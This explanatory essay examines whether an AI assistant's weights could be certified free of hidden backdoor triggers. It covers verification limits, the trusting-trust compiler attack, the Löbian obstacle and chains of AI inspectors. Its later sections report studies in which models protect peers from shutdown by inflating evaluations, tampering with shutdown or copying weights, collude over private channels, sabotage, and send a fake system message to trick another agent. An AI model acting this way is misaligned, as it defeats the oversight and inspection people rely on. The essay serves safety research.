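The field is further from verifying language models than the last row suggests. VGG-16 is an older design without attention, and some of its problems involve changing a single pixel. Language models are transformers, and the transformers in the competition are tiny. The team that supplied them made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also notes that methods able to settle every case scale poorly to attention layers. Qwen3.5-27B, the model that edited its own weights, is about 350,000 times as large as the larger of the competition's two transformers.

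Tools also run out of time on much easier networks. The competition's winning tool was tested on six image classifiers trained to have provable guarantees. It had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and failed to finish 2,994 of them. On one classifier, it failed to finish 14 per cent of the checks.

The properties are also modest, and most concern only a small region around a chosen input. For the sentence classifier, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes that list as input. One set of problems covers every possible state of a controller, but those controllers have only two to six inputs. A company that proved its assistant safe near a million ordinary prompts could still miss the trigger, which need not be near any of them.

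Interpretability may help, because someone who understands how a network works can leave out cases that don't matter. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues used an account of how small transformers pick the largest number from a list to prove lower bounds on their accuracy, and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) says this approach gives stronger guarantees than questioning a model from outside but does not yet scale. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described such proofs as limited to small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks claims about circuits, such as whether one extracted part of a network makes the same decisions as a simple reference program on every input in a stated range. It explicitly excludes whole language models.

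### The falling cost of writing proofs

Formal proofs used to take a lot of human labour, and AI has removed much of it. In 2026, AI agents wrote formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to thousands of pages. Mathematicians don't need to trust that the agents were honest, because a program checked every step.

Language models have also started to write verifiers. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created with Claude Code in two months, came second in the 2026 competition. People have good reason to want an independent check on the results of such a tool, or of one that people wrote. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that even mature verifiers have bugs and rounding errors that an attacker can exploit, and that proving a whole verifier correct would be nearly infeasible. If the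 verifier also outputs a certificate, only the program that checks the certificate has to be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) concludes that this checker should meet a higher standard, ideally with a proof of its own soundness. Researchers have already built a checker that meets this standard.

Making proofs easier to write will not by itself produce a certificate for a language model. Both theorems already had human proofs, so the agents had a guide and could be confident that a proof of manageable length existed. Nobody has even an informal proof that a large language model contains no triggers, and the shortest formal one might be too long to store. Mathematicians also knew exactly what they wanted to prove, and could state Fermat's Last Theorem in one line.

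### The missing specification

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the company wanted. No formal statement of "aligned" exists, and even "never inserts a vulnerability" is hard to write down, because whether code is harmful depends on what the program is for. Deleting a user's files is a serious fault in a calculator but is what a clean-up tool is meant to do.

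One way around this is to use a second network to check the first one's output. In one example from the competition, networks generate pictures of a road with a car at a requested distance. No formula gives the distance of a car in a picture, so the researchers attached another network that estimates it, and asked for a proof that the estimate matches the request. A generator would pass with the car at the wrong distance if the estimator mistakenly returned the requested one. Similarly, "this grader approves everything the assistant writes" is a precise statement, but its value as evidence about the assistant depends on how reliable the grader is.

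If the assistant wrote the statement to be proved, people would still have to trust the assistant. A misaligned assistant could formalise "aligned" in a way that it happened to satisfy, and then supply a valid proof. People therefore have to read and understand the statement themselves, which limits how long it can be. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes networks from a specification, so the statement exists before the network does. This may suit a small component with an exact job, but nobody has a specification from which to write a general assistant.

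### Trusting the checker and the machine

The company also has to trust that the checker does what its code says. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why reading the code is not enough. A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a machine runs. Thompson's attack has three steps.

1. Change the compiler so that, when it translates the login program, it adds a secret password.
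2. Change it further so that, when it translates its own source code, it adds both changes to the new compiler.
3. Delete both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but every compiler built with the doctored one inherits the trick. A doctored compiler could likewise produce a checker that accepts one particular false proof, and nobody would find anything wrong in the checker's source.

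David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a test for Thompson's trick that uses a second compiler from an unrelated source. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting compiler translates the same source code again. If the suspect compiler does not contain the trick and always translates the same way, the final product should match it bit for bit. The second compiler can have faults of its own, as long as it does not contain the same trick. The test is a good answer to Thompson, but somebody still has to read the source code, and the two compilers would be less independent if one AI model had written both.

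Because a proof is just a file, the company can also give it to several small checkers written by different authors and run on different makes of hardware. An attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

Finally, the weights in the proof must be the weights in use. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two files detects substitution, and any further training voids the certificate. Rounding is a harder problem. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer that keeps 16 digits works out (1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, and 1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 1. In *No soundness in the real world*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use such differences to detect where they are running and change their behaviour. These networks fooled every verifier in the study. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem in the competition, where a result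 very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers therefore fix the software version. A certificate for the assistant would likewise have to specify the software and hardware, or cover every order in which a machine might do the sums.

### Heuristic arguments

If proofs about large models stay out of reach, a weaker kind of argument might still be useful. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians argue for statements they can't yet prove. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2, but a simple argument suggests there are. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we assume that x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, about N/(ln N)² of the numbers up to N should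 begin a pair, and this count grows without limit as N increases.

The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A heuristic argument is therefore always open to revision, because someone may notice a connection between two quantities and have to correct the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, a heuristic estimator, that does this systematically. It takes a precisely defined quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess,

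Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ).

A proof checker establishes nothing about a claim until it receives a valid proof, whereas the estimator always gives a number and revises it as arguments come in. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

An estimator would be useful for certification because it could assess very rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. Suppose the assistant inserts a vulnerability only when two internal conditions both hold, and each holds for one input in 100,000. If the estimator assumes the conditions are independent, it would estimate the probability at one in ten billion, far below what random testing could measure. But even a correct estimate would provide little assurance if an attacker knew the trigger.

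Christiano and colleagues also think that a heuristic estimator might be able to trust itself in a way that Löb's theorem rules out for formal systems. If it learned that a persuasive argument for X exists, it could raise its estimate of X without seeing the argument. Löb's proof requires the system to accept the general statement "if I prove X, then X". The estimator would not have to accept anything like that, because it would treat the existence of an argument as a reason to believe X that later arguments could outweigh. This seems plausible, but it is hard to assess without an estimator to examine, and Christiano and colleagues call it speculation and advise most readers to skip it.

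Heuristic arguments can be sound and still mislead, which is a bigger difficulty for self-certification. Suppose X is the sum of three unknown numbers, each either 1 or −1, so the best guess is 0. A proof that one of them is 1 rightly raises the guess to 1, but if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1 and the new guess is further off than the old one. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. A misaligned assistant could present the calculation that gives one in ten billion and leave out that both conditions respond to the same feature of the input, which would make the true rate one in 100,000. So it matters again who chose the arguments, and the company would need someone other than the assistant to look for the ones it left out.

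## Handing the inspection to another model or a successor

The company could have a different model inspect the assistant's weights, perhaps the one that will eventually replace it. An assistant that would lie to get itself released may have a weaker motive to lie for another system. Investors rely on outside accountants for a similar reason.

Changing the inspector doesn't help with the computational limits, because Rice's theorem and undetectable backdoors constrain any inspector without the attacker's key. It does help with the logical limit, because an outsider who knows that a machine is truthful can prove things about it that the machine can't prove about itself. Whether it helps with dishonesty depends on what the new inspector shares with the assistant.

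### Which machines can vouch for which

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, says that one machine "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's code and also knows that the other is truthful. In these terms, Reinhardt's result is that no machine can totally endorse itself. It can endorse other machines, however, and Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, worked out how far this can go. Suppose we rank a collection of machines so that every path down the ranking ends after finitely many steps. There are truthful machines that fit either of these descriptions:

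- Each machine knows the exact code of every machine, including its own, and knows that all those below it are truthful.
- Each machine knows the exact code of those below it, knows that they and it are truthful, and knows that every machine has some code.

Either way, each machine totally endorses all those below it. In the first arrangement, a machine doesn't know that it is truthful. In the second, it does know this, but it knows only that it and the machines not below it have some code, not which code.

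Two ideal machines can't totally endorse each other. Suppose A and B did. A knows B's code, so it can run the code to find everything B knows, and it accepts all of this because it knows B is truthful. But B knows A's code and knows that A is truthful, so A would know both of these things about itself, which Reinhardt showed to be impossible. A longer circle of endorsements fails in the same way, because A also learns whatever B has learned from endorsing C. If the company had its assistant and another model certify each other, the two certificates could not both be total endorsements.

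Alexander also rules out an endless descent, in which each machine endorses the next for ever. The proof uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond infinity, and assumes that the machines know one basic fact about them. Each machine is assigned a height, the smallest ordinal above all those whose descriptions the machine knows to be genuine. If A endorses B, A can write a program that lists every description B knows to be genuine, and A knows that the list contains no mistakes. That program describes B's height, and A knows that the description is genuine, so A's height must be greater than B's. Ordinals can't decrease for ever, so the chain must end. If the machines have no vocabulary for ordinals, some endless descents do exist, though Alexander's proof doesn't construct one. A company would only use a finite chain of inspectors, so the ban on circular endorsement matters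 more in practice.

These results establish that logic allows one machine to vouch fully for another, but not how the first machine could find out that the second is truthful. In Alexander's constructions, the higher machine has the other's truthfulness as an axiom, and Alexander, not the machine, proves that the axioms are true. An inspector that read the assistant's weights would have to discover whether the assistant is truthful. Mistaken trust would also be harmful, because an endorser accepts everything the other machine asserts. Alexander notes that an agent which wrongly trusts a misbehaving one can be "infected by error".

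If an endorser always has the greater height, a machine that knows the code and the truthfulness of whatever it designs can't design anything of greater height than itself. Alexander treats height as a measure of intelligence and takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The evidence is weak, because designers don't need to know that their product is truthful. Developers already build models without knowing this, and they can't predict what the models will say even though they have every weight on file. The result is more useful for certification, since it means that an ideal machine can't fully vouch for a successor of greater height. Alexander mentions a loophole in which two designers each write half of the successor's code and keep it secret from the other, but then neither designer could certify the successor.

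### Whether the chain of supervisors has to end in an AI

Gumbau Mezquita reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about chains of inspectors, in which each AI supervises the one below it. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches sees only part of that system's behaviour, so the system can misbehave in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to represent all of that behaviour is itself a general AI and needs its own supervisor, so the AI at the top is uncertified however long the chain is. Gumbau Mezquita applies this argument to debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge, and to other proposals for using AI to supervise AI, and concludes that no level of supervisor strength is safe.

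The argument about weak supervisors is correct for testing. Its proof assumes that the supervisor sees the system's outputs only on a fixed set of inputs. The proof then changes the output on a single input outside that set, which is also how the coding assistant's trigger works. But a supervisor that reads weights is not limited to a fixed set of inputs. The checker that tested four multipliers for a pair of ReLU units only added and multiplied fractions, yet it covered infinitely many inputs. A weak supervisor can be good enough if something stronger finds the proof and the supervisor only has to check it.

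The argument about strong supervisors assumes that each one rewrites itself by a method that would make at least some safe systems unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether its safety status would survive such a rewrite. Like Rice's theorem, this result doesn't rule out certifying a particular program, such as a given supervisor. The company can also freeze the supervisor's weights. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a certificate can last once a system has stopped changing what it computes, but calls such a system narrow instead of general. That is an odd use of "narrow", since a language model with frozen weights can translate poetry, write software and prove theorems.

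The final inspector also doesn't have to be an AI. It could be a proof checker of a few hundred lines, which people can verify by reading it. It could also be a team of people with simple measuring tools. Nobody can certify the team, but it has a track record and others can repeat its measurements. Every system of inspection ends in something that people accept without a further certificate. Gumbau Mezquita is right that this makes the result conditional, but engineers accept the same condition when they certify an aircraft.

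Ending the chain of inspection with people is difficult because a team can't read billions of weights. It has to leave most of the search to AI and check the results. As with self-inspection, the team can test a trigger string or a short proof for itself, but if the AI reports finding nothing, the team has to rely on the AI's search.

### Why an agent that needs proof cannot approve its own successor

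Suppose the company lets its assistant write the model that will replace it. The assistant then has to vouch for a system that will make decisions the assistant has never considered. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that keep its goals and go on to build successors of the same kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent that acts only on proof can't approve a successor that reasons the same way.

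*The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* paraphrases the argument. Let S be the assistant's proof system and G its goal, for example that no vulnerability ever reaches a customer.

1. The assistant performs an action b only if it has proved in S that b → G, that is, "if I do b, then G".
2. It designs the successor to follow the same rule with the same system. By reading the design, it can prove that if the successor does b, then S proves b → G.
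3. To approve the successor, it has to prove that G will hold whatever the successor does. It therefore needs to get from "S proves b → G" to b → G itself, for every action b that the successor might take.
4. This step has the form Prov(b → G) → (b → G), so S would have to vouch for its own proofs.
5. By Löb's theorem, S can prove the step only for those actions where it already proves b → G.

The assistant could therefore approve a successor only if it had already proved that every action the successor might take was safe. That would defeat the purpose of having a successor, which is to find good actions the assistant would not have thought of.

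In a 2015 paper, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares used the name Vingean reflection for the ability that such an agent lacks. It means reasoning reliably about a more capable successor in general terms, without working out what the successor will do. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out how hard it is to write a character more intelligent than the author. The programmers of a strong chess computer do something similar. They can't predict its moves, or they would be as good at chess as it is, but they confidently expect it to win.

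The obstacle doesn't depend on the other system being more capable or free to act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds a helper to search for proofs in S. The helper reports that it has proved A. The machine has established that the helper reasons correctly in S, but from the report it can conclude only that S proves A, not that A is true. To accept A, it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed. The same problem arises without a helper. The machine might have a short proof that S proves A while the proof of A itself is too long for anyone to write out, in which case it could never act on A.

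### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

The least ambitious remedy is again proof-carrying code, with the successor attaching a full proof to each action it takes. Producing and checking every proof takes time, and some proofs are too long to write down.

An agent can also give its successor a weaker logic than its own. Let S₁ be S with the added axiom, for every statement P, "if S proves P, then P". An agent that uses S₁ can approve a successor that uses S. Similarly, an agent that uses S₂ can approve one that uses S₁, and an agent that uses S₃ can approve one that uses S₂. But the logic gets weaker with each generation, just as the ranks fall in Alexander's ranking. If the first agent uses S₃, its descendants can no longer approve anyone after three generations. A company might accept this limit, because it could start at S₁₀₀₀ and is unlikely to need a thousand generations. It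 is a poor solution for anyone who hopes that an AI could keep improving itself indefinitely.

Another option is to change the rule for acting. Weaver considers a machine that may act on A if it has proved either A or "S proves A". This deals with the helper's report, but it leaves two gaps:

- The machine may know that S proves A(n) for every number n, and still be unable to prove the single statement "for all n, A(n)" that would permit it to act.
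- It may prove "A is true or S proves A" without being able to prove either half. Each half would permit the action, but the combination doesn't.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses a related change of rule, in which a program proves that proofs of safety will exist in the future, rather than proving safety directly.

Weaver closes both gaps with a new symbol, □A, which means that A is assertible, or that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The system may always go from A to □A, but it has no general rule for going from □A back to A. It can then prove, about itself and in one sentence, that every one of its theorems is assertible:

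for every A, Prov(A) → □A.

A machine whose rule lets it act on □A can therefore rely on its helper. From the premise that each A(n) is provable, it can derive that each is assertible, and Weaver's axioms then let it derive that "for all n, A(n)" is assertible too. □A also follows from either half of "A is true or S proves A", so the machine can act in that case.

Löb's theorem isn't a problem here because the system states only that its theorems are assertible, not that they are true. But the system has to give up the law of excluded middle, the principle that either a statement or its negation holds, for statements about assertibility, because with that law it could prove that a contradiction is assertible. It also can't justify the step from "assertible" to "safe to act on", so the programmers have to build that step into its rule. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound,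 the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. That proof comes from outside the system and assumes that the arithmetic is sound, so the system still relies on its programmers for trust it can't establish itself.

Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the axioms of belief instead. It finds that the most popular sets of axioms run into the obstacle and offers two that avoid it. Any such logic has to drop at least one of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem, such as the assumption that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. The agent would therefore know less about its own beliefs than logicians usually assume.

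*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* suggests that an agent could believe in its logic from outside it, much as mathematicians believe in arithmetic. It would then accept a proof in that logic from any source, including a subordinate with more computing power. But the logic and the belief together form a larger system, and an agent using that system can trust the original logic but not the larger system itself. It could delegate work to agents that use the original logic, but it would face the old problem with a successor that shared its outside belief. The proposal is therefore equivalent to the earlier option of giving the successor a weaker logic.

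Today's models act without proof, so the obstacle doesn't stop them from approving a successor. They can judge one on evidence and accept some risk. Developers can also keep the problem small by letting a model learn without limit, but only through a procedure that people have fixed. The obstacle would become pressing if a developer wanted a proof that covers every later generation and relied on the AI alone to supply it.

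### What an inspector may share with the assistant

Without proofs, the value of another inspector depends on how often it would go wrong in the same cases as the assistant. The company can choose from roughly five kinds of inspector.

| Inspector | Errors it may share with the assistant | Motives it may share |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | All of them, since the weights are the same | The same goals, and so a reason to protect other copies |
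| A sibling from the same training line | Blind spots from shared data, and the same idea of good conduct if the same graders trained both | Any goal that the shared training produced |
| An older, weaker model | Some of the developer's earlier mistakes, and it may miss whatever is too complex for it | Fewer, if the bad goal arose later, and it has less skill at deception |
| Another developer's model | Habits learned from the same public text, or from the assistant's published outputs | Goals that happen to coincide, or a general tendency to help other AIs |
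| A human team with tools | Whatever errors its AI tools make | None of the assistant's own, but perhaps the employer's wish to release |

In the earlier case, a clean report from an inspector that misses 30 per cent of faults lowered the chance of a hidden fault from 10 to about 3 per cent. A clean report from a second inspector with the same miss rate lowers it further, to about 1 per cent if the two inspectors' errors are independent, but only to about 2.6 per cent if the second misses 80 per cent of the faults that the first missed. Most of the value of a second inspection therefore comes from the independence of its errors. A company can estimate that independence by giving both inspectors the same planted faults and counting how often they miss the same ones.

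The assistant whose graders rewarded it for leaving out security checks is a good test of the table. A sibling model trained with the same graders might read the weights correctly, find the components that suppress the checks, and approve of them. A rival company's model probably wouldn't approve of them, unless its own graders had made the same mistake. A human security expert would object at once if someone showed her the right components.

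The older model is an attractive choice because it may be too limited to plan a deception, but the same limits may keep it from noticing one. The smaller models in Fan and colleagues' study missed even a crude fault in damaged copies of themselves. The company could have the stronger model search and the older one check particular claims, but the stronger model would then decide where to look, and if it were misaligned, it would avoid the places that might reveal this.

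### Whether models go easy on one another

An inspector with different weights could still be reluctant to condemn another model. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) describe tests they ran in November for "welfare regard", which means behaving as though other models' interests mattered. They put five models (Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) into seven simulated workplaces. In one, a second agent needed space in a full computing queue, and the researchers counted how often the tested model gave up its own jobs. In another, a reviewer insulted a subagent, and the researchers checked whether the subagent's manager comforted it.

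Claude and Gemini treated models of their own family better than other models, and Grok treated its own family worse. Averaged over the seven settings, the difference was up to 13 percentage points. Claude favoured its own family in five of the settings.

Cassel and colleagues then separated the effect of a model's name from the effect of the model itself. In a setting where agents compete for resources, they told Claude that GPT-5.5 was Opus 4.8, and vice versa. Claude gave resources to GPT 51 per cent of the time when it was labelled as Claude, and to Claude 15 per cent of the time when it was labelled as GPT. The label clearly affected Claude's choices, but the underlying model had no significant effect. This is encouraging for audits, because a company can remove a label. It also suggests that Claude either didn't recognise other Claude models by their behaviour in that setting or didn't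 act on it, though an inspector with access to the weights would have much better clues to a model's identity.

The inspector's explanation would not reveal the bias. When Claude shared resources with a peer labelled as Claude, it said in 76 per cent of sessions that it was maximising efficiency. When it refused a peer with another label in the same situation, it said in 87 per cent of sessions that it had to focus on its own task.

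The study measured help and consideration rather than verdicts about alignment, so it bears only indirectly on inspection. In the most similar setting, a model monitored conversations between agents and decided whether to step in when one abused another. Claude favoured its own model family in that setting, but the preference did not appear again when the researchers repeated the test. They also can't tell what causes the behaviour, which might come from habits of politeness or a general tendency to be helpful.

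Other evidence is closer to an inspector's job. *Peer Preservation* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), cited by Cassel and colleagues, found that all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown by inflating its evaluations, tampering with the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere. A company should fear an inspector that inflates evaluations, and having different weights did not prevent this. In a real incident, about 700 AI agents joined an attack that was not part of their task. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated it, attributed their participation to "a general inclination to help their peers". Some agents risked their own task scores to test techniques for the others. It is unclear whether they cared about the others or regarded the whole group as themselves, but either way a company could not have relied on one of them to report another.

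An inspector may also soften its experiments. When the researchers asked models to build tests that put another model in an impossible situation, Claude gave the subject an unrequested way to leave in 29 per cent of cases. Across 66 open models, Claude voiced more concern for larger subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that concern rose with every increase in size. A large model might therefore get a gentler inspection than a small one. However, the models almost never refused the tasks that the researchers considered most valuable for safety. The researchers also saw no covert sabotage, which would be much more dangerous than changes an inspector openly announces.

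Communication between the two models adds a further risk. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Cassel et al., 2026) reports that in large groups of Claude agents, collusion began "almost immediately" once the agents had a private channel, and sabotage occurred when their objectives conflicted. An inspector can read a weights file without communicating with the model, but many of the best tools involve questioning it, and the model may use its answers to influence the inspector. In the computing-queue experiment, a Gemini agent tried to get space by sending a Kimi agent a fake system message, which said that the simulation had ended with a perfect score and told Kimi to cancel its jobs as a final step. The models usually recognized such tricks, but the company should still record everything the two models exchange and have people review a sample.

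### What auditors look at today

Developers already use AI investigators in their pre-release audits. Anthropic's auditors used natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6, and tools such as Petri have one model probe another in long adversarial conversations. The investigator is a different system from the model it inspects, but that model's developer usually chooses the investigator, sets its task and decides what to do with the findings.

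In the United States, voluntary commitments and state legislation of 2026 have begun to call for outside auditors. But auditing a developer is different from inspecting a model. An auditor can establish that the company ran the tests it promised, kept honest records and gave its safety staff the authority they were supposed to have. This would be valuable even if the auditor never inspected the model's weights, because it makes it harder for a company to discard an unwelcome report from its own inspectors. But a company could follow every procedure and still release an assistant with a trigger that none of them would find.

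What an outsider can learn about the model itself depends mostly on access. An outsider can run every experiment in the literature on an open-weight model, though some methods, including Kutsyk and Zieliński's, also need the training data. If the model is closed and the outsider has only the public interface, they see its outputs and sometimes a summary of its reasoning. They can't attach an introspection adapter or read activations, and they have no efficient way to find a backdoor like Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based one, which someone reading the weights might notice.

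Developers have good reason to guard their weights, since anyone who copied them would have the model. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, using machines that let them run experiments but not remove the weights. They would also need enough access to the deployed model to check that its digital fingerprint matches that of the file they inspected.
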